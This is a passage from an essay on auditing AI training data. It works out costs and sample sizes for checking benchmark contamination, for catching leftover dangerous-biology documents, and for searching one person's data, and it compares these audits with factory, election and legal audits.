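Suppose the developer reports a lead of three percentage points, or 15 questions, on a test of 500 questions. The auditor first searches the training corpus for the exact text of every question. Indexing ten trillion tokens at the speed reported for infini-gram would take one large server about two weeks and cost roughly $3,400, assuming $10 an hour.

Searching for reworded copies costs much more. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text. Ten trillion tokens are about 40 terabytes, so the same method would take about 59,000 GPU-hours, or $177,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A smaller embedding model would reduce the cost but might also lower recall.

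A language model then judges the closest passages. Taking 100 candidates per question from each of five parts of the corpus gives 250,000 pairs. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list from November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which is half the standard rate. At 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per pair, the judging costs about $500.

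To measure the recall of the whole search, the auditor adds 300 paraphrases written by people. These cost $2,500 if each takes ten minutes and the writers earn $50 an hour, the median rate for such work on AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). If the search finds 285 of them, its recall is at least 92% with 95% confidence. Suppose it also finds reworded copies of five real questions. If eight questions had copies, a search with 92% recall would find five or fewer only about 2% of the time, so the true number is probably seven at most. That is well below 15, so the lead stands.

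The paraphrases have to include every kind of duplicate that the claim covers. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that people had labelled exact or equivalent but did worse on more general problems, so a test with only simple rewordings would not reveal this weakness.

The total comes to about $183,000, nearly all of it for embeddings. A developer could instead limit the semantic search to its fine-tuning data. Embedding 330 billion tokens, the amount used for the largest K2 model, would cost about $6,000. The developer could then claim only that it found no verbatim copies anywhere and few reworded ones in the fine-tuning data.

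### Dangerous biology

Before planning this audit, the auditor can use an AI agent to look for systematic failures in the corpus. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an agent search tools and 26.5 million Slovak web documents that had already passed a standard filter. In all three runs, which cost less than $3 each, the agent found the same machine-generated content farm, which made up 5.32% of the collection. A native speaker who did not know where the documents came from confirmed six of the agent's seven findings. The speaker's labels measure how often a flagged document is bad, but not how much the agent missed, so the method can't support a bound on what it missed. It can show the auditor which kinds of documents to plant and which parts of the corpus to sample separately.

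The auditor then plants documents of ten kinds, such as journal papers, lecture notes and forum posts in several languages. Requiring the filter to catch all 300 documents of each kind would be too strict, because a filter with 99.9% recall would catch all 3,000 only 5% of the time. With 775 documents of each kind and up to three misses allowed per kind, the auditor can still show 99% recall for each kind, and the same filter passes all ten tests 92% of the time.

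Next comes a random sample of the retained corpus. The limit of 10,000 leftovers is one document in a million. To enforce it while allowing two hits, somebody has to label 6.3 million documents. The cost depends almost entirely on who reads them:

| Reader | Price per document | 6.3 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist, one document a minute | $1.42 | $8.9 million |
| Legal reviewer | $0.50–1.00 | $3.2–6.3 million |
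| AI-assisted legal review service | $0.11–0.50 | $0.7–3.2 million |
| Language model, as measured on Slovak text | $0.0034 | $21,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol at half price | $0.0014 | $8,800 |

The biologist's price assumes $85 an hour. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*, an advertisement for contract work on AI training, offers $80 to $90, and Fortune (2026) gives an average of $86 for all of Mercor's experts. The legal prices come from *The Pricing Pulse*, ComplexDiscovery's survey of 53 people in the legal document business. About a third of them did not know the price per document, and some reported prices outside the range in the table. The most common price range for AI-assisted review was $0.26 to $0.50.

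The last two rows cover only the model's fees. Šuppa and colleagues measured their fee on 400-character snippets, which would miss a recipe halfway down a page. The GPT-6.2 Sol figure assumes 1,300 input tokens and 20 output tokens per document. If the model also used 500 reasoning tokens per document, the fee would rise to about $25,000, still far below the cost of human readers.

The auditor can measure the model's sensitivity only on planted documents that got past the filter, and a good filter lets few of them through. If ten get through and the model recognises all ten, its sensitivity to such documents is at least 74%. To keep the upper limit on leftover documents at 10,000, the model would then have to read 8.5 million documents. Biologists should also read a random 30,000. If they find nothing, the auditor can conclude from their labels alone, without any assumption about the model,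 that there are fewer than one million leftovers. The audit report should give both limits.

| Part of the audit | Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | 7,750, ten minutes each to find or write | $110,000 |
| Sample for the model | 6.3 million documents | $9,000 |
| Documents the model flags | 6,300, read by two biologists for five minutes each | $89,000 |
| Sample for biologists | 30,000, one minute each | $43,000 |
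| Retained documents with the highest filter scores | 15,000, one minute each, to look for complete instructions | $21,000 |
| Total | | $272,000 |

The third row assumes that the model flags one document in 1,000. Raising the sample to 8.5 million would add about $34,000, mostly for checking more flagged documents. The total leaves out management and any fee a recruiting firm adds to the biologists' pay.

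The tolerance affects the cost more than anything else. If the earlier estimate of 82,000 leftover documents for *Deep Ignorance* is right, about 0.02% of that corpus held target content, and the models trained on it still scored close to guessing. An auditor could enforce a 0.02% limit by checking that 15,000 sampled documents are all clean, and biologists could read that many for $21,000. The stricter limit adds a safety margin for larger models, but nobody yet knows whether they need it.

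The auditor should also question the model about the topic without supplying the content. The two sides can agree on a score above which the developer must explain the result, though a high score would not prove that the filter failed. If the auditor adds membership tests, the specification should say what they are meant to show. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) separates three tasks: deciding whether the model saw one document, whether it saw a collection, and which documents in a collection it saw. The paper also warns that existing tests for collections assume independent documents, an assumption that pages from one website can easily violate.

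### One person's data

A random sample is useless to someone who wants to know whether a single page about them is in the corpus. Even a sample of 6.3 million documents would have only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of including that page. The auditor has to search the whole corpus for identifiers that the person supplies, such as a full name, old and new email addresses, a phone number, a street address and usernames.

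The search has to cover the different ways each identifier can be written. A telephone number in three groups has 16 forms, because each of the two gaps can contain a space, a full stop, a hyphen or nothing. An optional country code doubles that to 32. An e-mail address usually has one form. A common name produces many false matches, so the auditor might require the person's town or employer to appear nearby. Once the corpus is indexed, the searches take seconds or minutes. Reading 300 uncertain matches at one a minute takes five hours, which costs $250 at $50 an hour. Building an index just to answer one person's request would cost thousands of dollars, so the developer should keep one index for all requests.

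An honest report might read: "We found no document containing these two e-mail addresses or this telephone number in any of 32 forms. We did not search images, misspelled names or pages that describe you without these details." Leaving out images matters because Hong and colleagues found résumés that existed only as pictures.

A search service also creates a risk for the people it is meant to protect. LAION's developers recommended a public search tool so that people could find their own images in LAION-5B, but Hong and colleagues point out that anyone could use it to gather information about somebody else. The service should therefore check who is asking, send the results only to that person, and delete the identifiers afterwards. A match also has to lead to removal. When one person found their medical records through LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting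 the images was responsible.

### What each level of access supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) for audits of a company's safety and security. The table adds the developer's own statement as a starting point and applies the levels to a claim that content is absent. The sample wording in the last column applies their scheme but is not part of it.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may claim |
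|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | Nothing | "The developer says it filtered its data." |
| AAL-1 | The model's answers and probabilities, and written statements about training | "We found no sign in the model's behaviour that it learned this content." |
| AAL-2 | Parts of the training data and samples of the training logs | "The parts we examined contain at most this share." |
| AAL-3 | All training data, weights and detailed records of computing use | "The corpus has fewer than 10,000 leftovers, and the records show no other large training run." |
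| AAL-4 | The same, with attested hardware, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | "This holds even if the developer tried to deceive us." |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These audits cover much more than training data. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

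A corpus audit doesn't quite match any of these levels. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the parts they see are representative. If they can instead sample documents at random from the whole of a committed corpus, they can put an upper limit on how much of the excluded content remains in it, without years of access to the company's meetings and staff. Random sampling from a committed corpus is the most useful thing to demand now. It can't show whether the model also trained on undeclared files, and the audit report should say so.

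Greater access makes it more certain that the auditor has seen the right corpus, but it does not make the corpus cleaner or reduce the number of documents someone has to read. An AAL-4 audit with 30,000 labelled documents would support the same bound on leftover content as an audit with less access and the same sample.

### Factories, elections and courts

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects part of a delivery and rejects all of it if the sample contains too many defects. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) mentions the Dodge–Romig tables from the 1930s, which serve this purpose. A corpus audit can borrow the main idea of an agreed sample size and number of permitted defects. But a factory can inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones, whereas nobody can read ten billion documents, and deleting a document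 with the unwanted content after training does not remove what the model learned from it. The audit should therefore happen before training, with a later check that the training run used the same corpus.

Election audits are closer in one respect, because they assume somebody may be cheating. Rivest starts with the smallest fraud that could change the result. Suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts, and a cheat would not dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in any precinct. The cheat then has to corrupt at least ten precincts, and auditors need to check 103 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Checking a flat 1% of precincts, which Rivest says is not justified in general, would cover four and miss all ten corrupted ones about 90% of the time.

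The benchmark audit uses the same reasoning, with the developer's lead in place of the margin of victory. An audit for dangerous knowledge has no such margin, because nobody knows how many leftover documents would change what a model can do. A corpus auditor also has no independent record of what the developer collected, whereas election auditors can compare a machine's count with paper ballots that voters checked.

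Legal document review offers experience in searching text held by unwilling parties. The US Justice Department's antitrust division has a model agreement for software-assisted review. According to Lewis and colleagues, it covers only procedures in which the software finishes learning before the main review begins. They attribute the limited use of the alternative, in which learning and review continue together, to the lack of valid statistical guarantees for deciding when to stop. A developer who keeps adjusting the filter during an audit creates the same difficulty. The comparison fails on rarity, because legal teams often look for documents that make up 1% of a collection, while the biology audit looks for one in a million. A hired auditor also lacks a judge's power to order a party to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

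### Objections from developers

Developers may object that even a random sample reveals trade secrets, and 30,000 random documents would indeed give a competitor a good picture of the mix of sources. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The language model that processes the sample can run there too. The public report needs to include only the definition, the sample sizes, the number of hits and the resulting bounds.

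A harder problem is that the audit itself produces dangerous material: a detailed definition and a list of hits. A similar problem arose with faces in CommonPool. Its curators published the position of every face they had detected so that a program could blur it, and Hong and colleagues note that anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces. For biology, the auditor can keep the full definition and the hits within a small vetted team. Outsiders then have to trust the team's judgment about what counts as dangerous. A second team could check that judgment by labelling some of the same documents.

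Small developers can't spend $272,000 on one claim. But many train partly on public datasets, and one audit of a public dataset could serve everyone who uses it unchanged. Developers can also share tests. Šuppa and colleagues turned their agent's findings into rules that check all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, although this speed depends on measurements that the dataset's developers had already computed. A developer who can't afford any audit can make a narrower claim or make no claim at all.

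A developer might also choose a definition because the corpus will pass it. It helps to publish the definition and report results under several others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes checking 303,139 benchmark items for contamination under several published matching rules. The researchers then removed the matching items and confirmed that their main comparison still held. However, all the rules compared only wording, and the scan covered at most a million documents from each corpus. Developers can also choose auditors for their leniency. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay.

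Finally, an honest developer may fail the audit. A developer whose filter has 99.9% recall and leaves 1,000 documents in the corpus would still fail the planted tests or the random sample about 10% of the time, by bad luck. The specification can allow a second attempt with new documents and a fresh sample if the risk of wrongly passing is cut from 5% to 2.5% per attempt, which requires larger samples. The developer should also be able to dispute individual labels and have them reviewed by a reader who doesn't know which side objected. If the hits stand, the auditor should report that the audit did not establish the claim. Three hits in 6.3 million documents do not show that the corpus exceeds the limit of 10,000, and they are no evidence that the developer lied.
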